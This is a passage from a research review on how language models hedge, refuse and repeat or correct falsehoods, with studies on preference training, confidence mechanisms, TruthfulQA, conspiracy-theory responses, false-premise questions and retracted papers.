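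The five models differed considerably in how often they hedged their wrong answers. Gemma 3 27B left 80.9% of its wrong answers unhedged, while the newer Gemma 4 31B left 60.8%, although their error rates on complete questions were similar (41.7% and 38.6%). This suggests developers have considerable control over how often a model hedges. All five models also readily add caveats on topics that warrant them. About 91% of their answers to safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, included a safety warning.

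On specialist questions, hedging can fail to indicate which answers are wrong. *MRI-Eval* (2026) tested four models on the physics and operation of MRI scanners, without giving them answer options. Across 5,460 answers, hedging language predicted errors no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50).

A model's hedges might still reflect its own uncertainty. It could use "perhaps" differently from people but always at the same level of internal confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. They measured internal confidence from repeated answers, much as Yona and colleagues did, then averaged it over all the sentences in which a model used a given phrase.

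These averages carried over poorly from one set of questions to another. For GPT-5, the average for a phrase differed from the model's confidence in new sentences containing that phrase by 0.11 on the same kind of question and by 0.26 on other kinds. Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly stable order, partly because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as a phrase. When they left it out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether a model hedges is therefore weak evidence of its internal confidence, and whether it chooses "probably" or "possibly" is even weaker evidence.

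Refusals were rare on complete questions. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested failed to answer in only 12 of 710 cases, 9 of which involved the missing answer options. When a question lacked its subject, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed.

Models refuse more readily if the prompt offers them a way to do so. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) retested models on two-answer questions for which they had chosen an "Unknown" option. Without that option, they got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If we assume that models guess at random when they can't answer a question, they could answer about a third of the questions they had declined. When asked why they had abstained, they called the question unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases. A model's explanation of its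 own refusal is therefore weak evidence of the cause.

### How preference training discourages hedges

Models' reluctance to hedge seems to come largely from post-training. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models before and after training on human preferences. The base models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, and the preference-trained models did the opposite.

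They then used a publicly available reward model to score answers to questions about capital cities, varying how the answers began. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored 4.03 on average. Answers with emphatic openings ("I'm 100% certain") scored 0.82, and those with uncertain ones ("I'm not sure, maybe") scored −1.86. The reward model had apparently amplified a slight bias against uncertainty in the human judgments behind it, where expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the texts that people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected.

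Because such a penalty applies to wording, it should remove hedges from true and false claims alike. A flat denial such as "No, that's a myth" sounds confident, so it may escape the penalty, although Zhou and colleagues did not test this. If so, preference training would widen the gap between how models treat refuted and unrefuted falsehoods, as accuracy scores probably do.

Readers are unlikely to make up for the missing hedges. In an experiment with 25 participants, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. But people used hedges well when they were informative. In a version of the experiment where uncertain wording always accompanied wrong answers, a second group made the right decision 97% of the time.

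The models in this study date from 2023 or earlier, and the difference between the two Gemma models suggests that some developers have since made their models hedge more often.

### Tracing stated confidence back to training text

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the training texts that influence a model's stated confidence. Their method, TracVC, needs access to the training text, so they used mainly the open OLMo models. It works as follows:

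1. The model answers a question. A second prompt then asks for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the answer is correct.
2. A search engine finds the ten training texts that best match the words of the question and answer. It also finds the ten that best match the words of the second prompt and the stated probability. The first set might contain articles about the topic, and the second might contain unrelated passages in which someone reports a confidence level.
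3. For each text, a program computes a gradient, which describes how the model's internal numbers would have to change to make that text more probable. (To save computation, it considers only the numbers that represent input words.) It also computes a gradient for the whole exchange in step 1. The cosine similarity between the two gradients runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that training on the text would also make the exchange more probable, which is the sense in which the text has "influence".
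4. The program compares every text about the topic with every text about confidence, which gives 100 pairs per question. It counts the pairs in which the topic text has more influence and divides by the number in which the confidence text does.

A ratio above 1 therefore means that texts about the topic have more influence. The table shows the ratios for three models across all five question sets and for two of those sets separately.

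| Model | All questions | TruthfulQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 1.56 | 1.37 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.10 |

The topic text had more influence in about 59% of pairs for OLMo2-7B (an overall ratio of 1.42) and in about 44% for the larger OLMo2-13B (a ratio of 0.78). Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

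TruthfulQA is the most relevant column, because its questions concern misconceptions that many people have repeated and many others have refuted. Both 7-billion-parameter models had their highest ratio on this set, possibly because the search can find more texts that closely match popular misconceptions. OLMo2-13B's ratio on TruthfulQA was about the same as on other questions.

But these ratios cannot show whether refutations make a model less confident, because the search engine ranks texts by the words they share with the question and answer. "People use only ten percent of their brains" and "It is a myth that people use only ten percent of their brains" share most of their words, so the search can return either one, and no later step separates texts that assert a claim from texts that deny it. OLMo2-7B's ratio of 1.56 could come from either kind. A researcher could have another model classify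 the retrieved texts as assertions or refutations, as Jia and colleagues did for medical claims, and then compare the influence of the two.

The method also may not measure influence on confidence at all. When Xia and colleagues repeated the calculation without the stated probability, the overall ratios hardly changed (from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B). They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the ratio mostly reflects the question, the answer and the prompt, and so is weak evidence of why a model stated 0.9 instead of 0.5.

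### Components that write high confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured how strongly the model favored high numbers over low ones just before it wrote its rating.

They focused on confident wrong answers. They edited each conversation so that the model seemed to have given the correct answer, then checked which internal components behaved differently. A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later stages of processing, accounted for most of the preference for high numbers. Cutting 3,000 of Qwen's 527,743 internal connections removed 75 to 79% of that preference. The components that mattered were largely the same across different sets of questions.

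A further experiment tested whether these components respond to truth. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect", but the correct answer was "politician". The researchers replaced Qwen's answer with four alternatives in turn, and did the same for other questions.

| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Example | Average change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
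| The correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| The correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Another plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

The correct answer lowered the preference about as much as a nonsensical one did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to, and hardly at all to whether that answer is correct.

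This result, though, comes from wrong answers that the researchers chose because inserting the truth reduced confidence. In other cases, inserting the truth raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. So these models may also contain something that responds to correct answers.

The researchers also made the models less confident by weakening the ten most important components. In Llama, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.02. But Llama gets most of those questions wrong, so lowering its confidence in every answer would improve its calibration even if it were no better at identifying its errors.

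A model that learned an unrefuted falsehood from many documents may be as confident in it as in a fact. These components would then produce a high number for both the falsehood and the fact.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

Refusals for lack of knowledge seem to depend partly on whether the model recognizes a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns called features. They asked the models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

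One feature was active for known names, such as the movie *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for unknown names, including the invented "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". When the researchers strengthened the second feature, the smaller model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the first, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it would normally refuse to answer questions about.

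They had found these features in the base model, which had not been trained to refuse. Post-training apparently connected refusals to this existing familiarity signal.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot their company, Anthropic, released in 2024. Some features that promote a "can't answer" reply seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar names suppress them. Claude answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, it said it could find no record of such a person. When the researchers activated the familiarity features during the question about Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport.

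The same mechanism can let errors through. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous image recognition paper that he did not co-write. His name activated some of the familiarity features, though less strongly than Jordan's did, and these blocked the refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, Claude declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, an author of the study who is less famous than Karpathy.

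The evidence for this mechanism has weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues say their tools gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to change the features by far more than the features vary naturally. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether such features matter at their natural strength. They confirmed that a strong artificial push makes Gemma 2 2B refuse much more often. They then took the unknown-name feature's natural value from a question about an unknown entity and copied it into a matching question about a known one. If this feature normally caused the refusals, the model should have refused about as often as it does for unknown entities. But copying the value produced only a small fraction of the difference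 in refusals between unknown and known entities.

A broader signal, based on the average difference in activity between known and unknown entities, gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying it into questions about known entities had a strong effect, but removing it from questions about unknown ones had little. In Gemma, removing it had a larger effect than copying it. Familiarity probably affects refusals, but no single feature controls them.

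### How a familiar subject could carry a falsehood

Suppose several biographies wrongly say that a famous composer finished a symphony in Vienna rather than Prague, and nobody has corrected them. If a user asks a chatbot where the composer finished it, the familiar name suppresses the default refusal, and the model answers "Vienna", the city given in its training text. If the user then asks how sure it is, the components that produce high confidence respond to the answer it just gave. Preference training has also made the model less likely to begin with "I think". The user gets a confident false answer, and the model's caution never depended on whether the claim was true.

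If a model is asked for an obscure local composer's city, the unfamiliar name leaves the default refusal active, so the model may decline to answer even if it could have named the right one. Refusals would then be more common for obscure truths than for falsehoods about famous people.

None of these studies tested a falsehood copied from training text. The Karpathy example comes closest, but Claude seems to have invented that error. The prediction is still easy to test. Among unrefuted falsehoods that appear equally often in training text, models should refuse less often when the subject is more famous.

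Familiarity also cannot explain why models correct famous myths. Brains and vaccines are familiar subjects, so a mechanism based on recognition should let the model answer. Lindsey and colleagues note that the "can't answer" features also become active when Claude corrects or questions a user's assumption. For a famous myth, something other than an unfamiliar name must activate them, perhaps a learned refutation or a conflict with other things the model has learned. Researchers could apply the same tracing method to a famous myth and an unrefuted falsehood, and compare what activates these features in each.

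Some internal signals do predict errors about subjects that a model is willing to discuss. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma model that predicted whether the model's answer would be right or wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is most active where a writer says that something is unknown, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". It might therefore help predict errors about facts that training text describes as uncertain. The biographies in the example state their error as fact, so such a feature would have little to respond to.

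### Training hedges to match internal confidence

Some researchers have tried to make a model's wording reflect its internal confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten of a model's own answers to each of 5,654 questions and calculated, for each answer, what share of the others did not contradict it. They matched each share to a phrase, based on studies of how people interpret such phrases. A share between 0.55 and 0.70 became "likely", for instance, and one above 0.90 became "certain". Another language model worked the phrase into the answer, and the researchers trained the original model on the results.

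The score for this is 1 if the wording matches internal confidence perfectly and 0.5 if the two are unrelated. Three models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training. Prompting them to express uncertainty raised their scores to 0.55 to 0.59, and the training raised them to 0.71 to 0.79. The share of right answers fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points after training for the model tested on several sets of questions. The trained model produced answers such as "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The wording is odd, but the reader can tell that the name is a guess.

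This training could help with invented facts. If a model names a different paper each time someone asks what a researcher has written, its answers contradict each other, and the training would teach it to hedge. But if all ten answers about the composer's symphony were "Vienna", the model would learn to write "It is certain that" before the false answer.

Eikema and colleagues deliberately treat correctness as a separate problem, left to the model's original training. When a model has copied an error from its training text, whether it hedges would depend on whether other documents had led it to give a different answer. If enough biographies named Prague, some of the ten answers would probably name it too, and the model would learn to hedge on "Vienna". Those biographies wouldn't have to mention the mistake, so a conflicting account could lead to a hedge even if nobody had refuted the false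 one.

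## Famous falsehoods, new ones, and familiar ones in new wording

Comparing falsehoods can help separate the two hypotheses, which a single famous falsehood can't do. A month-old conspiracy theory may be just as false as a sixty-year-old one, but far fewer documents refute it. Rewording a familiar myth leaves the number of refutations unchanged but makes the claim look less like the sentence that people refuted.

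### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA in 2021 to test for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers a model gives because they are likely in its training text. When they asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis.

For TruthfulQA, researchers first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tested them on GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 of the same kind without first testing them on the model.

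The best result came from GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant who could use the internet. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided a false statement, so "No comment" and "I don't know" qualified. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's. Changing the prompt affected how often GPT-3 was truthful but had no significant effect on how often it was both truthful and informative. The encouraging prompt apparently made the model more evasive but no better at correcting myths.

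Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of open models similar to GPT-3, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Lin and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning their training text better, including its errors.

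Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a vague answer was impossible, so vagueness alone probably doesn't explain why small models scored well. The phrasing of the questions probably didn't confuse large models in particular either, because larger models did better than smaller ones when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia.

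GPT-3's training text came largely from the web, so it presumably included many pages that debunk these myths, but GPT-3 still repeated the myths. As with Jia and colleagues' medical claims, refutations didn't guarantee a correction. We can't infer from these results how GPT-3 treated misconceptions in general, because the first round of selection removed the ones it got right, and those may have been the most refuted.

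### How scores rose

Scores have improved greatly since then. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), the test's creators judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tried, was probably close to human level on the current two-answer version. They introduced that version after *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions.

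Post-training probably accounts for much of the improvement, since it reduces common misconceptions in particular. But some of it comes from exposure to the test. For *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), Haimes, Wenner and colleagues wrote new questions to match TruthfulQA's "Misconceptions" category. To check the match, they gave both sets to models that predate TruthfulQA, and the models did about equally well on each. They also found that neither people nor a trained classifier could pick out the new questions better than chance.

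They then tested twenty more recent models. Some scored as much as 16 percentage points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The gap was 11.1 points for GPT-4 and 13.1 for GPT-3.5.

The obvious explanation is that these models had been trained on the public questions and their answers. Each published copy of the test is, in effect, another document refuting its myths. The new questions might also concern slightly less famous myths, since TruthfulQA had already used many of the best-known ones, and the older models may have been too weak to show the difference. In either case, models did better on myths whose corrections had probably appeared more often in their training data.

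### Seven chatbots and nine conspiracy theories

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) tested both old and new falsehoods. In November 2024, they asked scripted questions of seven chatbot configurations: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity, and Grok-2 Mini in its normal mode and its "Fun Mode". The questions were written to sound like those of a casually curious person. Some were neutral, and others assumed a conspiracy theory was true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?"

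Five of the theories were old and thoroughly debunked:

- the government spreads harmful substances through aircraft trails ("chemtrails");
- someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald was behind President Kennedy's assassination;
- the US government carried out the 9/11 attacks or knowingly let them happen;
- Barack Obama was born in Kenya;
- a global plot aims to replace white populations (the "Great Replacement").

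The other four had emerged in the preceding months:

- Democrats created and controlled Hurricane Milton;
- Haitian immigrants in the United States were eating pets;
- Donald Trump staged the July 2024 attempt on his life;
- Trump or his advisers rigged the 2024 election.

The researchers coded each response for ten features, including whether it countered the theory with facts, avoided answering, or presented the theory and the official account as equals, which they call "bothsidesing". They chart the results for each theory and describe them in words. The table summarizes their description and adds how well each result fits the two explanations.

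| Theory | Typical response | Fits refutation frequency? | Fits a rule about the topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemtrails (old) | Factual correction with reliable sources | Yes | No obvious reason for a rule |
| 9/11, Obama's birthplace (old) | Factual correction with reliable sources | Yes | Yes |
| Great Replacement (old) | Factual correction, fewer sources, frequent disapproval | Yes, except for the disapproval | Yes |
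| Kennedy assassination (old) | Non-committal, with bothsidesing and suggestions for further reading | Only if assertions are also very common | Only if developers made no rule |
| Hurricane Milton (new) | Factual correction with reliable sources | No, unless the chatbots searched the web or generalized from older claims | No obvious reason for a rule |
| Haitian immigrants (new) | Factual correction, fewer sources, frequent disapproval | No, with the same exceptions | Yes |
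| Staged shooting, rigged election (new) | Similar corrections, but considerably fewer | Yes | Partly |

The age of a theory doesn't determine how firmly chatbots respond to it. They were least firm about the oldest event on the list, and as firm about a hurricane from the previous month as about 9/11.

Leading questions didn't weaken the corrections either. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of replies to leading questions and 73% of replies to neutral ones. Jia and colleagues found the opposite with medical claims, but they tested models directly, while FitzGerald and colleagues tested finished products, some with web search. Either the topics or the products could explain the difference.

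### Refutations or developers' rules

FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that developers design safeguards selectively, paying most attention to racism, national traumas such as 9/11, and established political controversies such as Obama's birthplace.

Gemini's behavior is the clearest sign of a rule. It answered 36 questions with one of three nearly identical stock messages, typically that it couldn't help with elections and politics for now. The size of the sample the researchers used to check their coding suggests that each chatbot received about 90 questions, so Gemini refused roughly 40% of them this way. A model is very unlikely to have learned such a message from ordinary web text. We can't tell from these refusals whether Gemini could identify the theories as false.

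A comparison within one topic also favors rules as the explanation. Chatbots responded with disapproval especially often to questions that alleged Israeli involvement in 9/11, and even Grok's Fun Mode, which treated most theories as a joke, didn't present both sides. The general "inside job" theory has presumably been refuted more often than this variant, so if refutation frequency alone explained the responses, the general theory would have met with more disapproval.

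That evidence has two weaknesses. The two coders agreed least on disapproval, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement, and most other features scored above 0.8). A model could also learn to disapprove without any rule, because people who write about antisemitic claims usually condemn them. The model would then be imitating the tone of the refutations, regardless of how many there were.

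Other results don't fit the rules explanation well. The chatbots corrected the chemtrails theory as firmly as any other, although it involves neither racism nor national trauma. They also treated Kennedy's assassination, which was a national trauma, as an open question. FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that developers now see the Kennedy theories as a harmless curiosity.

How often a claim has been refuted easily explains the chemtrails result, but the Kennedy result is harder to explain this way because people have been refuting those theories for decades. The balance between refutations and assertions may matter more, as it seemed to in Jia and colleagues' document counts. If books and documentaries promoting a Kennedy conspiracy are about as common as accounts rejecting one, a model that imitates all of them will present both sides. FitzGerald and colleagues also note that genuine questions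 about the assassination remain open. If so, a non-committal answer is partly justified, and the result would also fit the falsity hypothesis.

The theory that a political party created Hurricane Milton is the most interesting case because it was only weeks old. Chatbots with web search could have found recent debunkings, but search can't explain every firm answer if some of the products lacked it. The claim that someone controls the weather is much older than this hurricane, so a model could apply what it had learned from refutations of the general idea. Gemini's reply called the claim "a conspiracy theory that has been circulating on social media", which a model could write without any information about the storm. The claim's implausibility could also have led to firm answers, since a political party can't make a hurricane, whereas a staged shooting is physically possible.

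The weaker corrections for the two Trump theories are consistent with models correcting claims less strongly when those claims have been refuted less often, but Gemini's refusals on political topics probably contributed. If one of seven configurations never answers, the share of replies with a factual correction can't exceed 86%.

Developers' rules seem to explain the refusals better than refutation frequency does, and perhaps the disapproval too, while refutation frequency explains the factual corrections at least as well as rules do. The two explanations are hard to separate because developers presumably write rules for the claims they have heard of, which are the famous ones. A researcher could count supporting and opposing documents for all nine theories in an open corpus and then question a model trained on that corpus, before and after post-training. If the model already treated the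 topics differently before post-training, developers' rules couldn't be the cause of those differences.

### False claims and conspiratorial text on the same topics

Another way to test for topic rules is to hold the topic fixed. In *CONSPIRED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) took 50 claims that fact-checkers had rejected, on subjects such as COVID-19 and vaccines, and matched each with a passage on a similar subject from an article on a conspiracy website. They then asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to rewrite each text to sound more journalistic.

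The models complied without objection on 19.7% of the fact-checked claims and 40.3% of the conspiratorial passages. Claude objected in some way to 92% of the fact-checked claims. GPT-4o refused outright on only 3 of the 50 passages. A rule covering vaccines as a topic should have affected both kinds of text about equally, so such rules can't be the whole explanation.

Bates and colleagues attribute the difference to conspiratorial rhetoric, which they think safety training fails to cover. But fact-checkers have refuted all of the claims, while few people will have refuted a particular paragraph from a fringe website, so the models may have objected more to the claims because they recognized them. The passages were also usually much longer than the claims, and some express suspicion or contempt without stating anything checkable. To separate these causes, someone would have to reduce each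 passage to a one-sentence claim and compare claims of equal length with and without published refutations.

### When a theory is only days old

A model with few refutations to draw on might still warn the reader that little is known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They instructed a chatbot to reduce belief in conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life, and had it talk to people who believed them, starting three days after the attempt. They did the same in September 2025, within about a week of the assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist.

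Another model classified each of the chatbot's sentences by strategy, and the researchers compared the results with earlier conversations about classic conspiracy theories. In the Trump conversations, the share of sentences that used facts and logic was 9.7 percentage points lower, and the share that stressed how much was still unknown was 7.2 points higher. The chatbot also asked more open questions and more often told people to rely on credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer and his motives, and in the Kirk conversations the chatbot used strategies close to those it used for classic theories, though it talked more about the harm conspiracy theories do.

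The chatbot rebutted a theory when plenty of evidence was available and recommended caution when there was little. A study that counted only denials would have underestimated how much the chatbot warned people about the new theory, which is a reason to record denials and expressions of uncertainty separately.

These conversations don't show whether a chatbot would have warned anyone unprompted, because the researchers had told it that the theory was a target for debunking.

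### Climate falsehoods restated with doubt

Van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, tested the same falsehoods in different wordings. They began with 211 false statements from Climate-FEVER, a public collection of fact-checked claims about climate change. They asked a small version of GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V2 16B whether each statement was true or false. For each model, they kept only the statements it had called false, which left 181, 136 and 110 respectively.

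They then had another model rewrite every statement in six ways that express doubt, and checked the results by hand. The rewrites presented the claim as possible, as probable, as a conditional, as a question, as the word of a vague source, or as a belief (with phrases such as "it is believed that").

After these changes, the models no longer answered "false" for 24 to 28% of the statements, depending on the model. The belief wording had by far the largest effect, changing the answer about half the time. The question form had the smallest effect on GPT-4o, changing its answer in 16% of cases.

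The models still answered "false" about three-quarters of the time, so they weren't just matching the exact sentences that fact-checkers had rejected. But rewording a claim doesn't change the refutations of it, so the drop in "false" answers must come from the wording.

Some of those changes from "false" were reasonable. Van de Sande and colleagues point out that "Some people believe the earth is flat" is true, because it is about people's beliefs. A model that answers "true" to "It is believed that the climate isn't warming" may be making the same distinction. The researchers also counted every reply other than "false" as a change, including replies that repeated the question. They take no position on the right answer to a doubtful version.

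Each model also estimated, on a scale of 1 to 100, how often people make a statement of that type. The higher the estimate, the more likely the model was to drop its "false" verdict. The results are odds ratios, which give the factor by which the odds of dropping the verdict grow with each extra point. Over ten points, GPT-4o's 1.071 becomes 1.071¹⁰, or about 1.99. The last column shows the effect of a ten-point increase on a statement that starts with a 25% chance of losing the verdict.

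| Model | Odds ratio per point | Odds ratio for ten points | Chance of losing "false", starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (small version) | 1.071 | 1.99 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 1.049 | 1.61 | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.025 | 1.28 | 30% |

If these estimates reflected real counts, the finding would support the idea that models are less willing to reject claims that people make often. Van de Sande and colleagues liken this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before.

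But the estimates come from the models themselves, and nobody compared them with a corpus. A model might guess that people say a statement often because it finds the statement plausible, so the estimate may result from the verdict rather than explain it. The rewording could also affect both the estimate and the verdict. "It is believed that" suggests a common opinion and makes the sentence easier to accept as true, and the reported regression doesn't separate the six kinds of wording. For Llama and DeepSeek, the estimates explained little of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.03 and 0.04, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4o).

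Climate-FEVER is public, so a researcher could count how often each claim is asserted and how often it is refuted in an open corpus, and use those counts in the regression instead. The same study should include true climate statements restated with doubt. Without them, the researcher couldn't tell whether the doubtful wording makes models less accurate or just less likely to give any verdict.

### Falsehoods hidden in a question

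People often ask questions that take a false claim for granted. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2025) introduces EchoMist, a set of 2,691 queries based on 216 false claims. Some are direct questions about whether a claim is true, but most presuppose that it is, such as a question about how far to live from a 5G tower to avoid the radiation. The claims come from logs of real chatbot conversations and from social media posts linked to articles by the fact-checking site Snopes. The researchers also had GPT-4 write queries based on these claims.

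The study tested 15 models, and another model rated each answer from 1 (accepts or reinforces the falsehood) to 5 (identifies and fully corrects it). A score of 3, the closest to a hedge, means the answer questions the claim and suggests checking it. When the falsehood was hidden in the question, Llama 3.1 70B scored 1 on 57% of the queries, GPT-4 on 37.3%, and OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15, on 25.8%. All the models did much better when asked directly whether the claim was true.

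To test whether the models could identify the claims as false, Guo and colleagues turned them into multiple-choice questions with the options "true", "false" and "I don't know". Llama 3.1 70B got 81.8% of these right, so it must often have accepted a premise that it would have rejected if asked about it directly, whether it had learned about the claim from refutations or in some other way.

Guo and colleagues used the same questions to measure a model's uncertainty, based on how evenly it spread its probability over the three options. The three models they analyzed tended to score lower on false claims they were more uncertain about, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.55. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a model can only correct a claim if it is fairly sure that the claim is false. But they also found that uncertain models reinforced falsehoods more often, where a cautious person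 would have expressed doubt. If this also holds for unrefuted falsehoods, a model that is unsure about one will probably still go along with a user who assumes it is true.

Guo and colleagues compared false claims that first appeared before 2024, which were very likely in the models' training data, with false claims that first appeared in 2025, mostly after the models' training cutoffs. This comes close to varying how often claims had been refuted while keeping their truth fixed. Most models accepted or reinforced more than 70% of the newer claims, a much higher rate than for the older ones, and they rarely suggested checking the claim. Falsity can't explain the difference, since all the claims were false.

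Models hedged less on the newer claims, but this doesn't show that refutations make them hedge. For a 2025 claim, the training text lacks the assertions as well as the refutations, and often any mention of the event. The queries may also differ. The chatbot logs predate 2025, so the newer claims must have come from social media, where the collected queries were about twice as long. Still, if rarity alone made models hedge, they should have hedged more on the newer claims.

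Training can change this behavior. Tulu 3's developers built it from Llama 3.1 and trained it partly on questions with false premises. It identified and corrected hidden falsehoods over 12 percentage points more often than Llama did. Those training questions came from other subjects, so Tulu probably learned a general habit of checking premises and not just refutations of particular claims. That habit might help a little with falsehoods that haven't been publicly refuted, although the model would still need some reason to doubt them.

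### True claims that resemble debunked ones

A model could score well on all these tests by objecting to anything that sounds like a myth. To rule this out, a test needs true claims that sound equally suspicious.

Guo and colleagues tested two remedies. One has the model first check the query for misinformation and adds a warning to its instructions if it finds any. The other supplies search results. A method could succeed on EchoMist just by contradicting every premise, so the researchers also wrote a true counterpart for each false claim and had GPT-4 write questions that assume the true version. The first remedy improved GPT-4's handling of false premises by 13.4% and the second by 15.7%, and the models still mostly accepted the true premises. But more than half of the answers to false premises still got one of the two lowest scores.

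These true counterparts share a subject with a debunked claim but don't necessarily sound like one. Namjoo and colleagues designed a sharper test, though for classifiers rather than chatbots. In TruthfulQA, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The researchers reversed this pattern for 131 new questions about misconceptions. The false answers were long, hedged and opened with a negation, while the true answers were short, plain assertions.

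The researchers trained simple classifiers on TruthfulQA to recognize true answers from the internal activity of nine small models. On the reversed questions, five of the nine did worse than chance. The one based on Llama 3.2 3B picked the true answer 26.7% of the time, and 45.0% when they trained it on a version of TruthfulQA with most of the stylistic clues removed. On ordinary factual questions, that change in training made no significant difference for any of the nine.

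The classifiers based on TruthfulQA had therefore learned, to a large extent, what a refutation sounds like. Post-training on similar examples could teach a chatbot the same thing. The chatbot would then hedge on a true claim that sounds like a myth and accept a false one stated in plain, positive wording, as unrefuted falsehoods usually are.

Real conspiracies would make good test items for chatbots. Bates and colleagues mention Watergate and mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency as cases where suspicions of a secret plot proved correct. A model's training data will include many confirmations of both, so a proper test would need lesser-known conspiracies, such as price-fixing schemes that appear in a few court records. A researcher could mix these with invented schemes of the same kind and compare how often a model hedges on the real and invented ones.

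Newer tests mostly still draw on famous falsehoods. *Phare* (2025), a safety test for language models, takes false claims from Wikipedia articles on topics such as pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and has a model restate each one as if it were true. It then presents the claims to chatbots with varying pressure to agree. This is useful for studying flattery, but like benchmarks drawn from fact-checking sites, it leaves out false claims that haven't been publicly refuted.

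## Retracted scientific papers

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, usually because of misconduct or a serious error. Retractions are useful for testing the refutation hypothesis because a popular paper usually gets much more attention than its retraction notice. A model may therefore have learned a claim from many documents and its retraction from only a few.

Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis (2021), in *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric*, compared the attention received by 3,097 retracted papers and their retraction notices, using a score that combines mentions in news and social media. Overall, papers and notices received about equal attention. But of the 168 most popular papers, 156 scored higher than their notices and only 12 scored lower. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted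 papers*, found that most papers are no longer getting attention by the time the journal retracts them.

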